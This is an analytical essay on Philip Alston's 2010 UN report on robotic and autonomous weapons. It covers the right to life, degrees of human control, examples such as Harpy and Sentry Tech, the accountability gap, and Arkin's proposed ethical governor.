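# Philip Alston's 2010 Report to the UN General Assembly on Robotic Weapons

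## The office, the law and the report

Philip Alston's 2010 report on robotic weapons is part of a longer United Nations document on unlawful killings, A/65/321, dated 23 August 2010. Alston, a law professor at New York University, wrote it as the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, a post he had held since 2004. About half of the document's 22 pages concern robotic weapons, from guns that a soldier fires by remote control to machines that might one day pick their own targets. Alston argued that these weapons bear on the right to life and that human rights organisations had given them almost no attention. He said the UN Secretary-General should convene a group of experts to advise on them.

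Alston's *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) has a cover page that reads "Note by the Secretary-General", because the Secretary-General passes such reports on to the General Assembly, where all member states sit. Although the title calls it an interim report, Alston describes it in the opening line as his final report to the Assembly. He had probably left office by the time it appeared, since a June 2010 notice from NYU Law, *Philip Alston files final reports as special rapporteur to the United Nations*, gave July as the month of his departure.

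### What the office can do

The Human Rights Council, a body of UN member states that meets in Geneva, appoints independent experts called Special Rapporteurs to examine and report on one subject each. The office concerned with executions dates from 1982, and Amos Wako, Bacre Waly Ndiaye and Asma Jahangir held it before Alston. Its holder can write to governments, visit countries whose governments agree, and publish reports, but cannot order a government to do anything or put anyone on trial.

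Alston openly acknowledged how little this could achieve. His last report to the Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010), submitted that May, records that he sent 523 letters to 87 states about more than 6,250 people between December 2004 and March 2009. These letters typically set out the facts of an alleged killing, analysed the law and asked the government for its account. About half got no reply, and a quarter got a largely satisfactory one. The United States left 12 of 18 unanswered. Alston also asked to visit 53 countries. He made 14 visits, and 35 governments either never replied or never approved a visit. He later followed up with ten of the countries he had reported on, and fewer than half answered his questions about what they had done. He still defended the visits because he thought a number of them had brought improvements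 that a count of formal replies would miss.

Alston used "extrajudicial executions" for any killing that violates either human rights law, which protects individuals against the state at all times, or humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The term therefore covered more than the firing squads and death squads that the title of his office suggests. Killings by police took up much of his time, but he argued that rapporteurs had also reviewed wartime killings since the office began, and that their mandate covered every armed conflict, whether between states or within one. Whether a killing in war is lawful depends partly on how the attackers carried it out, so Alston's reports had already dealt with airstrikes, cluster bombs and suicide attacks.

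His successor, the South African jurist Christof Heyns, gave a further reason in a 2016 report. Heyns wrote that other UN bodies also deal with weapons but do not play the same role in domestic police use of weapons, so nobody would cover that use if the Human Rights Council did not. The report is excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects both men's writing on these subjects.

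### One killing under two bodies of law

Human rights law includes the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life. States may not suspend that right even in an emergency, as Heyns notes in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). In an armed conflict, humanitarian law also applies and largely determines which killings count as arbitrary.

On 3 November 2002 a missile struck a car in Yemen and killed six men, including Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda leader allegedly responsible for the bombing of the American warship USS Cole. Later that month Jahangir, then Special Rapporteur, asked the United States how the strike was consistent with international law. Alston later described the strike as the first credibly reported CIA drone killing.

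In an armed conflict, the attackers could lawfully target al-Harithi if he was a fighter, or a civilian taking a direct part in the hostilities. A fighter does not have to be attacking anyone to be targeted, so they could kill him as he drove along a road. The same rule would cover the other five if they were fighters too. If they were civilians, the attackers could not target them, but a strike that killed them could still be lawful if the expected civilian deaths were not excessive in relation to the military advantage of killing al-Harithi. This is the rule of proportionality in humanitarian law. The attackers would also have to take precautions, such as checking who was in the car.

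Outside armed conflict, the same strike would have to meet the standard for police, who may shoot to kill only when someone is clearly about to kill and there is no other way to detain that person. A man can be arrested and tried for a past bombing, but nobody may fire a missile at his car unless he is on his way to kill and cannot be stopped. Nor may anyone weigh the deaths of his companions against the value of the target. In Alston's reading of human rights law, a drone strike in these conditions arbitrarily deprives anyone it kills other than the target of life. He concluded that targeted killing by drone is almost never likely to be legal outside armed conflict.

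A state might respond that it was defending itself in advance against a group on foreign soil and could not capture the target. Alston accepted this argument in theory but thought that very few real cases would meet its terms, which require a threat so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. He compared it with the "ticking bomb" scenario used to defend torture, where a rare imagined emergency can become a standing exception.

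The missile is the same in both versions of the case, and for that reason Alston rejected the suggestion that drones are unlawful in themselves. A missile fired from a drone is legally like one fired from a helicopter, and each particular use has to be assessed separately. But in both versions somebody has to judge whether a particular person is a fighter or is about to kill. A machine that took over that judgement would clearly fall within the concerns of this office.

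### From targeted killings to robots

A/65/321 has three subjects: new technology for human rights fact-finding, targeted killings, and robotics. Its summary begins with the complaint that human rights organisations seemed determined to stay in the twentieth century. Alston had told the Council in May that his own letters to governments still went out mostly by fax.

The pages on fact-finding discuss how technology could help investigators, who relied on long interviews with witnesses. A massacre could stay unknown to outsiders for months. Alston pointed to Ushahidi, a platform Kenyans had built during the violence after their 2007 election, which let anyone with a telephone report an abuse and see it on a map. He also cited Amnesty International's use of satellite images to document the destruction of villages. He was wary, however, because false reports could discredit true ones and a repressive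 government could read the messages. He proposed a separate expert group on this subject.

Targeted killing means the intentional, planned killing by a state of a specific person who is not in its custody. Alston had examined the practice three months earlier in his *Study on targeted killings* (2010, A/HRC/14/24/Add.6). He criticised the United States, Israel and Russia for claiming the right to kill in far too wide a range of circumstances and for failing to show that they had obeyed the rules. In August he told the Assembly that the United States had given no substantive response and that Israel and Russia had ignored the study. In the two months after he submitted it, news organisations had reported ten more American drone strikes along the border of Pakistan and Afghanistan. The strikes killed an estimated 64 to 112 alleged militants, and nobody outside the American government could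 say how many of them were civilians. Alston asked states to disclose at least who may be killed, where and when, what precautions they take, and what they do after killing civilians illegally. He denied that any of this would expose intelligence sources.

Robotics takes up 28 of the document's 49 paragraphs. Alston's report to the Council in May gave no sign of this focus, and robots are not among the nine subjects it lists for future research, which include mass graves, corruption and peacekeeping. The topic more likely came from his study of targeted killings, because two concerns he raised there about drones reappear in August. He had written that a weapon which spares a state's own forces would tempt leaders to stretch the legal limits on whom they may kill, and that operators who work through screens thousands of miles from the battlefield might develop a "Playstation" mentality. A/65/321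 extends the first concern to the decision to go to war at all, and uses the word "Playstation" again.

People chose each target of the drones in the earlier study, and the danger lay in how they chose and how little they disclosed afterwards. In August, Alston changed the scope and asked what would happen if people had less and less part in choosing targets.

Alston thanked Sarah Knuckey and Hina Shamsi for their research and expertise, and five others for research assistance. Knuckey and Shamsi worked in the Project on Extrajudicial Executions at his university's law school, and had also been his senior advisers on the May report. Knuckey continued to work on the subject in 2012, when she helped prepare background materials for Heyns and host a meeting of experts for him.

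### Why human rights organisations had neglected robotics

Alston thought the neglect was understandable. Floods in Pakistan, killings and sexual violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and gang killings in Mexico all seemed more pressing, and armed robots seemed to belong in an Asimov novel or a Terminator film. He also gave four reasons why specialists treated the subject as exotic, something to take up only once the machines were in use.

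Alston wrote that much of the information stayed inside military research establishments and specialist scientific literature. His own footnotes weaken this point, since they cite American military planning documents on public websites, Israeli newspapers, *Wired* and *Popular Mechanics*. A determined outsider could evidently learn a good deal. Alston is more persuasive when he says that most human rights specialists lacked the training to understand the technology, because a public document is of little use to someone who cannot judge its contents. He added that, for the public, the attractions of robots greatly overshadowed their possible drawbacks. He saw the attractions himself and granted that some of this technology could save the lives of civilians and soldiers.

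The last reason was geographic. Countries of the North had the money and skill to build the machines, while much of the harm would fall on poorer countries in the South. Alston did not say why this should keep human rights organisations quiet, but presumably he meant that the people best placed to learn about the weapons were also the least likely to be harmed by them.

Alston's analysis rests on two stated assumptions. One is that robotic technologies matter a great deal for the right to life and that work on them should begin at once. In his conclusions, he argues against waiting until the weapons exist, complaining of a "catch-up mentality" of adopting new approaches only after the old ones have plainly failed.

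The other assumption is that engineers can build respect for human rights and humanitarian law into the machines, even though military needs drive most of the research. Alston said this would happen only if human rights organisations pressed the governments and companies concerned. The assumption is open to more doubt than his brief statement suggests. Some of the writers he cited thought that people draw on values and ethics that a robot cannot reproduce when they apply the rules of war. If they are right, some decisions may be unfit for a machine, however it is designed. Alston took no position on this, and in his final paragraph he left it to the proposed expert group to ask whether lethal force should ever be fully automated.

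### Whether Alston was the first

Alston was not the first person to raise the issue of autonomous weapons, although *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* credits him with raising it first, in his 2010 report. The chapter is about the work of the Special Rapporteurs, so it may mean only that he was the first of them to do so.

Alston wrote that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left the subject almost entirely unexamined, but that some military lawyers, philosophers, ethicists and roboticists had begun to study it. He listed eleven of their works in a footnote. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey had published an article on automated killers in 2007. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney had written a report on the risks and ethics of military robots for the United States Department of the Navy in 2008, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin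 had written a book on how to govern such robots' lethal behaviour in 2009.

In A/65/321, his 2010 report, Alston wrote that robotic armies could make it easier for leaders to choose war. Much the same argument had also appeared within the UN twelve years earlier, in a report by the Secretary-General, A/53/202. Heyns, in his 2013 report, quoted one sentence from paragraph 98 of that document, according to which more capable autonomous vehicles might allow nations to carry out acts of war without the restraint that comes from their people's response to loss of life. Heyns gave no date for the document, but a later report by the Secretary-General, *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1999), gives it as 28 July 1998.

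The same follow-up report describes A/53/202 as a survey of trends in nuclear, space, materials, information and biological technology. Outside experts wrote the assessments by updating papers they had prepared for a 1990 conference in Sendai, Japan, and the Secretary-General reproduced the assessments as the experts' own views. According to a United Nations record, the survey went before the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in the autumn of 1998. The Assembly then asked member states for their opinions. By July 1999 only the United States had replied. Its reply was a few sentences about transfers of technology with both civilian and military uses, and did not mention autonomous vehicles.

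An expert had raised the prospect of war by autonomous machines, at least in passing, in a 1998 UN disarmament paper, but the sentence Heyns quoted concerns the political restraints on going to war, not whether particular killings are lawful. Alston was the first Special Rapporteur on executions to take up autonomous weapons, and probably the first UN human rights expert to treat them at any length as a question about the right to life. States first discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

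## Remote-controlled, supervised and fully automated weapons

The most widely used robotic weapons in 2010 were driven, aimed and fired by a person from a distance. Alston began with these and moved on to weapons that need progressively less from their operators. He did not set out a formal scale, but paragraphs 23 to 28 of his report describe four degrees of human control: direct remote control, partial automation in which a person makes each decision to fire, supervision, and full automation.

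Under direct remote control, the operator does everything. A soldier drives the BomBot, a small vehicle, up to a roadside bomb, drops an explosive charge beside it, and drives the vehicle away before the charge goes off. SWORDS, another small ground robot, can carry machine guns, rifles, or grenade and rocket launchers, and its operator watches through video cameras from up to two miles away. According to the defence analyst P. W. Singer in *Robots at War* (2009), the first ground robot to wound or kill anyone in Iraq was the MARCBOT, a cheaper machine that looks like a toy truck and costs $5,000. Soldiers normally used it to look under cars, but one American unit fitted its MARCBOTs with Claymore mines and sent them into alleys where insurgents were waiting.

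A semi-automated weapon can take off or navigate by itself, but a person still picks the target and fires. The military calls this having a "man in the loop". Alston put the Predator and Reaper drones, which the United States and the United Kingdom flew in Iraq and Afghanistan, in this category. The operator and the chain of command still make the decision to kill, as they do with any other weapon.

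With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can override it. Alston cites United States Air Force planners who expected machines to respond to threats within micro- or nanoseconds and people to move increasingly into this supervisory role. Developers were working on swarms, in which one operator would monitor a group of armed aircraft linked by a wireless network. Each aircraft would fly itself to an area and use image processing and artificial intelligence to detect threats. Alston did not say who would authorise each shot, so a swarm could have a human in the loop or on it. The US Army did specify that its ground robots would need permission to fire, with two soldiers supervising ten robots. Singer doubted that this arrangement would work.

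A fully automated weapon finds and attacks its target without anyone approving the attack. The US Department of Defense had said that it would not automate the final decision to fire for a significant period, although it expected to automate many earlier steps. Alston contrasted this with the view of Arkin and other roboticists that autonomous attacks were only a matter of time. Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) reports that by 2007 the US Army had already asked for proposals for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention".

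Alston reports that the United States had fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 and more than 6,000 in 2008. It had deployed fewer than 100 unmanned ground vehicles in 2001 and nearly 4,400 by 2007, though the 2007 number was presumably a projection, because Alston took the ground figures from a Pentagon report of October 2006. The totals include unarmed machines, such as the three-foot Ravens that soldiers throw into the air to see over the next hill. The figures are good evidence that the American military had adopted unmanned machines very quickly, but they don't indicate that people were losing control of them.

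### Two border guns and a radar hunter

Alston gave two examples of countries that were reportedly deploying or developing weapons that could remove people from the decision to kill. One was Sentry Tech, a system of machine guns that Israel began mounting in about 2007 on watchtowers every few hundred yards along its border with Gaza. Sensors detect a possible target and send the information to a command centre, where a soldier tracks the person and decides whether to shoot. Soldiers had shot dozens of alleged terrorists this way. In March 2010 they killed one person and injured four, and it was unclear from press accounts whether those shot were farmers or gunmen.

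All of this is remote control. Sentry Tech belongs on Alston's list only because of a plan for a "closed loop", in which no person would take part in identifying, targeting or killing anyone. The same gun on the same tower would then go from remote-controlled to fully automated, and a farmer in a nearby field couldn't tell the difference.

South Korea's SGR-1 is an unmanned gun tower that the army began to test in July 2010 in the demilitarized zone on the border with North Korea. It uses heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software to alert operators to possible intruders. The operators can speak to the person through the tower before they decide whether to fire its machine gun. According to press accounts, the tower could also fire on its own. In his 2013 report, Heyns still described these robots as run by people but equipped with an "automatic mode". The SGR-1 has a human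 in the loop as the army uses it, but it would already count as a fully automated weapon if judged by what it can do, and switching between the two may only require changing a setting.

Harpy is harder to classify because Alston and Heyns described it in opposite ways. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target. Alston listed it with the Predator and the Reaper as a weapon whose targets people choose. Heyns called it an autonomous "fire-and-forget" weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters.

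Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), supports Heyns. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them. IAI also advertises that a crew can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. This seems decisive, because people who do not know where a radar is cannot have selected it. They decide when and where to launch and what kind of target the weapon will look for, but nobody approves the strike itself. A manufacturer has reasons to exaggerate, but Military Periscope's reference entry *Harpy lethal UAV* also calls the weapon autonomous and fire-and-forget.

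Alston's mistake affects his more important claim, in paragraph 27, that nobody had yet used armed robotic systems against targets on any more than a semi-automated basis. That claim was wrong if Harpy had hit a radar before August 2010. IAI advertises Harpy's success in combat but gives no dates, so Harpy's record doesn't show whether Alston was wrong.

C-RAM, an American gun system, is a better counterexample. It detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds by radar and automatically directs rapid fire at them. More than 20 were in service in Iraq and Afghanistan by early 2009, and Singer wrote that they were already shooting down incoming fire without human command. Alston evidently had access to this information, because he cites *Robots at War*, which describes C-RAM, on a different point.

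His statement can still be correct if "targets" means people, which is probably what he meant, since the right to life does not cover objects such as mortar rounds. Harpy is still relevant to his subject, because radars often have crews, and a weapon that homes in on a radio signal can kill the people beside the transmitter.

### Why supervision may not amount to control

A supervisor can stop a wrongful attack only if they have time to step in and can tell that the attack is wrong. Heyns argued in paragraph 41 of his report that a supervisor may have neither the time nor the knowledge, because robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and the information behind those decisions may not be accessible in practice. In such a case, he wrote, people are out of the loop, and he would treat the weapon as fully autonomous whatever its operators call it. A person needs about a fifth of a second just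 to react to a light, and a machine that takes a microsecond per decision could make 200,000 decisions in that time.

People may also fail to use the power they have. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system for defence against missiles and aircraft, which was in the mode, out of four, that gives people the most control. Aegis had marked the airliner on the crew's screens as an Iranian F-14 fighter, a plane half its size. The airliner was on a steady course and was broadcasting a civilian signal, but none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the computer, and they authorised the shot.

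Singer thinks the crew of the Vincennes trusted the machine more than their own data. But he also mentions that the captain had a reputation for being overly aggressive, which could be another explanation. Singer's other example of misplaced trust is clearer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes that the system had classified as Iraqi rockets, and the crews had only a few seconds to disagree. The Vincennes had a human in the loop on Alston's scale, so the weakness that Alston and Heyns saw in supervision can also affect weapons that need a person's approval for every shot.

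Alston also worried about how many machines one person controls. He wrote that operators' performance falls by an average of 50 per cent when they control even two unmanned aircraft at a time, and that the risk of lethal error rises as people supervise more machines. His two sources are Singer, who gives the 50 per cent figure but names no study, and *Human-Robot Interface*, a 2006 US Army review by Chen, Haas and colleagues. The review's discussion of how many robots one person can handle does not contain the figure, but it mentions a 2003 experiment by Dixon and others in which pilots found fewer targets with two aircraft than with one.

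Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) probably describe that experiment in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, a report prepared under an Army contract. Their experiment is the most likely origin of the 50 per cent figure.

Student pilots at the University of Illinois (24 according to the abstract, 36 according to the methods section) flew simulated missions with one aircraft and with two. On each leg they looked for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for faults, and at the end they had to circle a building, zoom in and report, for example, how many tanks stood around it. They did worse at all three tasks when flying two aircraft, but by different amounts. Their performance dropped less when the computer steered the aircraft along the flight path, or when they heard instructions and alarms instead of reading them.

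If the figure does come from this experiment, it is an average across tasks on which performance fell by different amounts, and better equipment would have changed it. The bigger problem is that Alston used the figure to warn about supervision, but in the basic version of the test the pilots controlled the aircraft directly with a joystick. They also fired no weapons. The experiment is decent evidence that one person struggles to fly two aircraft and search the ground at once, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the aircraft fly themselves and the person only has to stop a bad attack.

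Other experiments support the general worry. Chen and colleagues describe one in which operators with three robots found no more targets than operators with a single robot, and fewer of them finished in time. In another, two-person teams did more than twice as well in difficult scenarios as people working alone, however many robots they had. An army could respond by adding operators, but it buys unmanned systems partly to save on personnel. The Illinois results suggest it could automate more of the work instead, which would be cheaper. The limits of human attention can therefore become a reason to leave people fewer decisions, a pressure Singer also saw.

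### What "autonomous" means

Alston called the lack of agreed definitions an initial hurdle and distinguished two meanings of "autonomous". Some people use the word for machines that can act on moral and ethical reasoning, while others use it for any machine that can act independently of human control, such as a drone that lands by itself. The second meaning is broad enough to include a thermometer registering the temperature. In March 2010, the British Ministry of Defence had complained that definitions of "autonomous" and "automated" differed widely even within the United Kingdom.

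The definition of "autonomous" matters because a government that applied the word only to machines capable of moral reasoning could promise never to build an autonomous weapon and still buy Harpy. Alston asked states to seek a shared understanding of these systems but did not propose a definition.

In 2013, Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, as weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human involvement once a person has activated them. He noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, endorsed this definition. A weapon can meet it without any moral reasoning, and Heyns warned that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will. People remain part of what he called the "wider loop", because they program the robot's goals and decide when to switch it on.

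He also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can work in an open setting, so its actions may be hard to predict, especially in the chaos of war.

These definitions seem inconsistent with Heyns's own examples. After launch, Harpy selects and engages targets without further human intervention, so it meets the definition of LARs. Yet in the paragraph where he lists Harpy, Heyns wrote that robots with full lethal autonomy had not yet been deployed. He may have meant only weapons that target people, or he may have considered a radar seeker too simple to count. The definition contains neither limit, so taken literally it covered at least one weapon already on the market in 2013.

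### The forecast for 2015

Alston cites a 2003 study for the US Joint Forces Command, which he knew from a 2007 article in *Harper's*. According to the article, the study predicted that by 2015 robots would be able to hunt down and kill the enemy with limited human supervision. Singer reports that in 2005 the same command suggested, in a paper subtitled *Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years.

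For weapons that seek out equipment, the 2015 date was if anything too late. In its 2025 brochure, IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience in combining an unmanned aircraft with a missile. That goes back to about 1985, though it may include forerunners of the present Harpy. A newer model, the Mini Harpy, has a camera as well as a radar seeker, so it can also strike targets that emit no signal. It can circle for at least 80 minutes with a seven-kilogram warhead, and IAI offers both fully autonomous and man-in-the-loop operation.

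But the forecast about hunting down "the enemy" was presumably about people. Picking a fighter out of a crowd is much harder than finding a radar by its transmissions, and IAI's advertising does not show that its weapons can do it. We also can't tell how often armies use a weapon without supervision just because it can work that way.

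## Why robotic weapons raised right-to-life concerns

Alston gave the case for robotic weapons before he set out his concerns. An army can send a robot where a soldier would probably die. He cited a 2006 Pentagon report that called the destruction of robots in place of soldiers "the preferred outcome". He thought robots might spare civilians too. A machine has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. It does not get tired or want revenge, and it could keep a record of what it did. Heyns added in 2013 that robots do not rape, and that future machines might disarm or immobilise people whom soldiers would have killed.

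Alston replied that these advantages were hypothetical and that the people who designed actual weapons might not build them in. Arkin, the best-known advocate of robots as more ethical soldiers, conceded much the same. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argued that a robot should value civilian lives above its own survival, but admitted there was no guarantee that anyone would give it that capability. An army may prefer robots that shoot first, because it will lose more of them if they wait to be fired on.

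A machine without fear or anger also lacks the sympathy and remorse that, as Alston noted, often restrain fighters. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the example of a child pointing a gun. The law might allow a soldier to shoot, but the soldier might think of their own children and try to capture the child instead.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

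Human rights law and humanitarian law both bind states and individuals and seek to hold them to account. When a soldier fires a weapon by remote control, investigators can usually identify the soldier and the commander and ask what each knew. Alston argued that this becomes harder as machines take over more of the decision. Responsibility might lie with the programmer, an official who approved the program, the commander in charge of the robot, a soldier who could have stepped in but did not, the manufacturer, or the government. He asked whether there could be cases in which civilians had clearly died unlawfully but it would be right to hold no individual accountable.

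Heyns used the term "accountability gap" for the possibility that nobody could be held responsible for what a robotic weapon did, and he found a difficulty with holding each likely party responsible. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. But few commanders may understand a robot's software well enough to predict what it will do. Many people build such a weapon, and probably none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so in a foreign country and often could not afford it. Heyns concluded that if there was such a gap, using the weapon should count as unlawful. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already argued that this gap made fully autonomous weapons unethical.

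The argument is weakest for governments, because a state that deploys a robot is responsible for what its armed forces do with it even if no soldier is found guilty. Heyns suggested that the law might need to put more weight on states and less on individuals. That would help victims only if states paid compensation, and Alston knew from his own unanswered letters how easily a government can ignore a complaint. State compensation also does little to deter the officials who approve bad weapons.

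Arkin thought that individual responsibility could survive too, if people accepted it before the robot left. He and his colleagues designed a "responsibility advisor", a program that an operator has to get through before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the program checks them over a network.
2. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved.
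3. The program displays, one at a time, the conditions under which the robot must fire, along with news reports of relevant cases. The operator has to accept each condition.
4. The operator does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since their training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

If the robot's legal checks later prevent it from firing, two people have to authorise an override, and the program reports both people to military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing.

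Arkin and colleagues had built only part of this. In a limited test, an experimenter played a naive user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared in two scenarios. One was based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, and the other on a video of a helicopter attack in which the pilot was ordered to kill a wounded man. The team left it to later experiments to determine whether operators would take in the warnings or obey the law any better.

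A typed name establishes who accepted the risk, but it does not help that person foresee a mistake, and criminal liability generally depends on what someone knew or intended. If a robot kills a family because of a fault that nobody had noticed, the operator who signed is the easiest person to blame but may be the least at fault. Sparrow argued that punishing a commander in such a case would be unjust, and it would still be unjust if the commander had signed. Arkin and his colleagues thought the problem manageable because people could inspect the robot's written rules and trace a bad decision to whoever wrote or approved them. For the same reason, they limited their argument to robots that do not learn. That exclusion matters more today because modern AI systems learn most of their behaviour, so nobody can inspect it as a set of written rules.

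They also pointed out that armies already use weapons with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles, and that few people consider these unethical. Missiles sometimes go astray without anyone being guilty of a crime, and the law treats the deaths as accidents. This comparison fits a mechanical fault better than a machine's bad judgement about whom to shoot, because a soldier who judged as badly might face a trial. The gap in accountability therefore seems real but narrower than Heyns feared. Under existing law, a commander who sends out a weapon known to make mistakes can be held responsible, as can an official who approves an unlawful rule. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when everyone acted reasonably and the machine still shot people whom no careful soldier would have shot.

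To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know what the machine detected, what its program did with the information and what its supervisors saw. Alston cited a 2008 meeting at Harvard at which some participants said that unmanned systems did not archive information, so a soldier could blame the machine. He replied that states have a legal duty to account for their use of lethal force, and that every unmanned weapon, however automated, should make investigation easier. Heyns went further and suggested that reviewers should have to examine all footage of lethal attacks, whoever had died. Recordings would be better evidence than the memories of frightened soldiers, but the state that fired the weapon would also hold the recordings.

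### Whether a machine can obey the law

Alston's second argument was about preventing deaths, because even a perfect system for assigning blame would apply only after someone had died. In a city where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to work out from people's behaviour whom they may attack, and then judge whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive.

Alston wrote that such decisions take judgement, often in situations that change quickly and are hard to categorise. He said nobody knew what criteria would show that a machine could make them, or how to evaluate a program whose makers said it could, but he did not rule out the possibility.

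Arkin's answer was an "ethical governor", a program that checks every attack the robot proposes before the weapon can fire. It uses a list of prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and a list of orders for the mission, such as an instruction to attack enemy convoys. The governor blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition or that no order requires. If an attack passes both checks, the governor searches for the weapon and release point that should destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. It still blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for the importance of the target.

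In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor prevented it from firing because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point from which a bomb would miss both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

The governor's choice was based on a table. Arkin's team graded targets from one to five by military importance and set a limit on civilian harm for each grade, from none at the bottom to a high level at the top, using values they called hypothetical. A real army would have to define "excessive" harm in such a table before the mission, without knowing who would be in the taxi. The simulated aircraft also identified its targets correctly, and Arkin acknowledged that his design assumed real machines would one day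 do so in the confusion of battle.

Sharkey disputed that assumption in *Death strikes from the sky* (2009), warning against trusting the technology too far to protect innocent people. His later paper, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, called for a ban on autonomous targeting by free-ranging robots. Human Rights Watch illustrated the problem with a frightened mother who runs after her two children, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, while a robot might classify them as one person running towards it and two others with weapons.

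Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that proportionality depends on context and on subjective estimates of value that are hard to quantify, which directly challenges anything like Arkin's table. But Asaro (2009) also argued, in *Modeling the moral user*, that the design of a remote-controlled weapon affects its user's ethical decisions. The mislabelled airliner on the screens of the Vincennes is an example.

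Alston cited Sparrow alongside Sharkey and Asaro, but Sparrow was less pessimistic about the technology. According to Arkin and his colleagues, he readily accepted that robots might one day be able to tell war crimes from legitimate force. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argued that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings was stronger than critics had usually acknowledged, though he still found something ethically wrong with it. Heyns also thought that a robot's ability to comply with the law would depend on the situation. It might comply if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but might not if it had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

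Arkin compared robots with human soldiers, who commit atrocities, and did not expect the robots to behave perfectly in battle. That standard is fair, but someone has to measure whether a robot meets it, and Alston complained that nobody knew how. His argument has held up better than the more confident claims about what machines cannot perceive. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2010, but an army still needs a way to establish that a weapon is safe to use among civilians.

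Alston had reason to doubt that armies would wait for this. He wrote that the American military admitted it might deploy robots without the tests needed to show that they were reliable. The passage he quotes, from a 2009 Pentagon planning document, is somewhat milder. It says that the military had fielded some unmanned systems in Iraq and Afghanistan without the usual "reliability and maintainability infrastructure", but it does not mention tests, and many unmanned systems carried no weapons. According to the document, however, the military knowingly risked unreliable equipment to save soldiers' lives. That risk is easy to defend for a robot that looks under cars, but an armed robot that fails may hit people other than the soldiers it was meant to protect.

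Alston also cited Air Force planners who thought unmanned aircraft might become capable of nuclear strikes before anyone had developed safeguards for them. He asked what would stop insurgents or terrorists from hacking a lethal robot.

### A shooting on the Gaza border

Alston wrote that Sentry Tech was used in the March 2010 shooting near Beit Lahiya in Gaza, which killed one person and injured four, but he was probably wrong about the weapon. His source was Waked's news story *Palestinians*, in which Waked does not name a weapon for this shooting. Waked mentions the remote-controlled guns only in connection with another incident about ten days earlier.

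The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights described what appears to be the same event in its *Weekly Report on Israeli Human Rights Violations in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2010). It reported that Israeli troops fired four flechette shells, which scatter metal darts, at Palestinian fighters about 700 metres from the border, killing a 19-year-old and wounding one other person. The UN humanitarian office OCHA, in *Protection of Civilians* (2010), identified both as members of an armed group that had reportedly tried to plant a bomb near the fence. The dead man also had a gunshot wound to the neck, so a Sentry Tech gun might have fired too, but neither organisation mentions one.

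Alston's version of the case is still useful. Suppose a soldier at a screen saw five people in a field and fired. An investigator would ask what the camera showed, how long the soldier watched and what the orders were. In an armed conflict, the soldier could lawfully shoot gunmen. If the five were farmers and the soldier knew it, the shooting was a crime, and a commander who had ordered it would share the blame. If the soldier reasonably took farmers for gunmen, the shooting may have been a lawful mistake. The stricter police standard would also protect gunmen who were not about to kill anyone.

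If Israel had completed its planned "closed loop", the gun would have fired by itself, and much would have depended on its instructions. OCHA reported that Israeli forces were enforcing a 300-metre "no go area" inside Gaza by firing at Palestinians nearby, and that they injured a farmer and a man collecting scrap metal that week. A machine could easily shoot everyone inside such a zone, because it would only have to measure distance. It would kill farmers, but the officers who approved the instruction would be responsible, so there would be no accountability gap.

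It is harder to hold a person responsible when the gun's instructions are lawful. If its programmers programmed it to shoot only gunmen and it misidentified a hoe as a rifle, they could cite their tests, the commander could blame the programmers, and the soldiers on duty could say that nobody had asked them. Unless records showed that someone knew the gun made such mistakes, an investigator might find nobody to charge, although Israel would still be responsible as a state.

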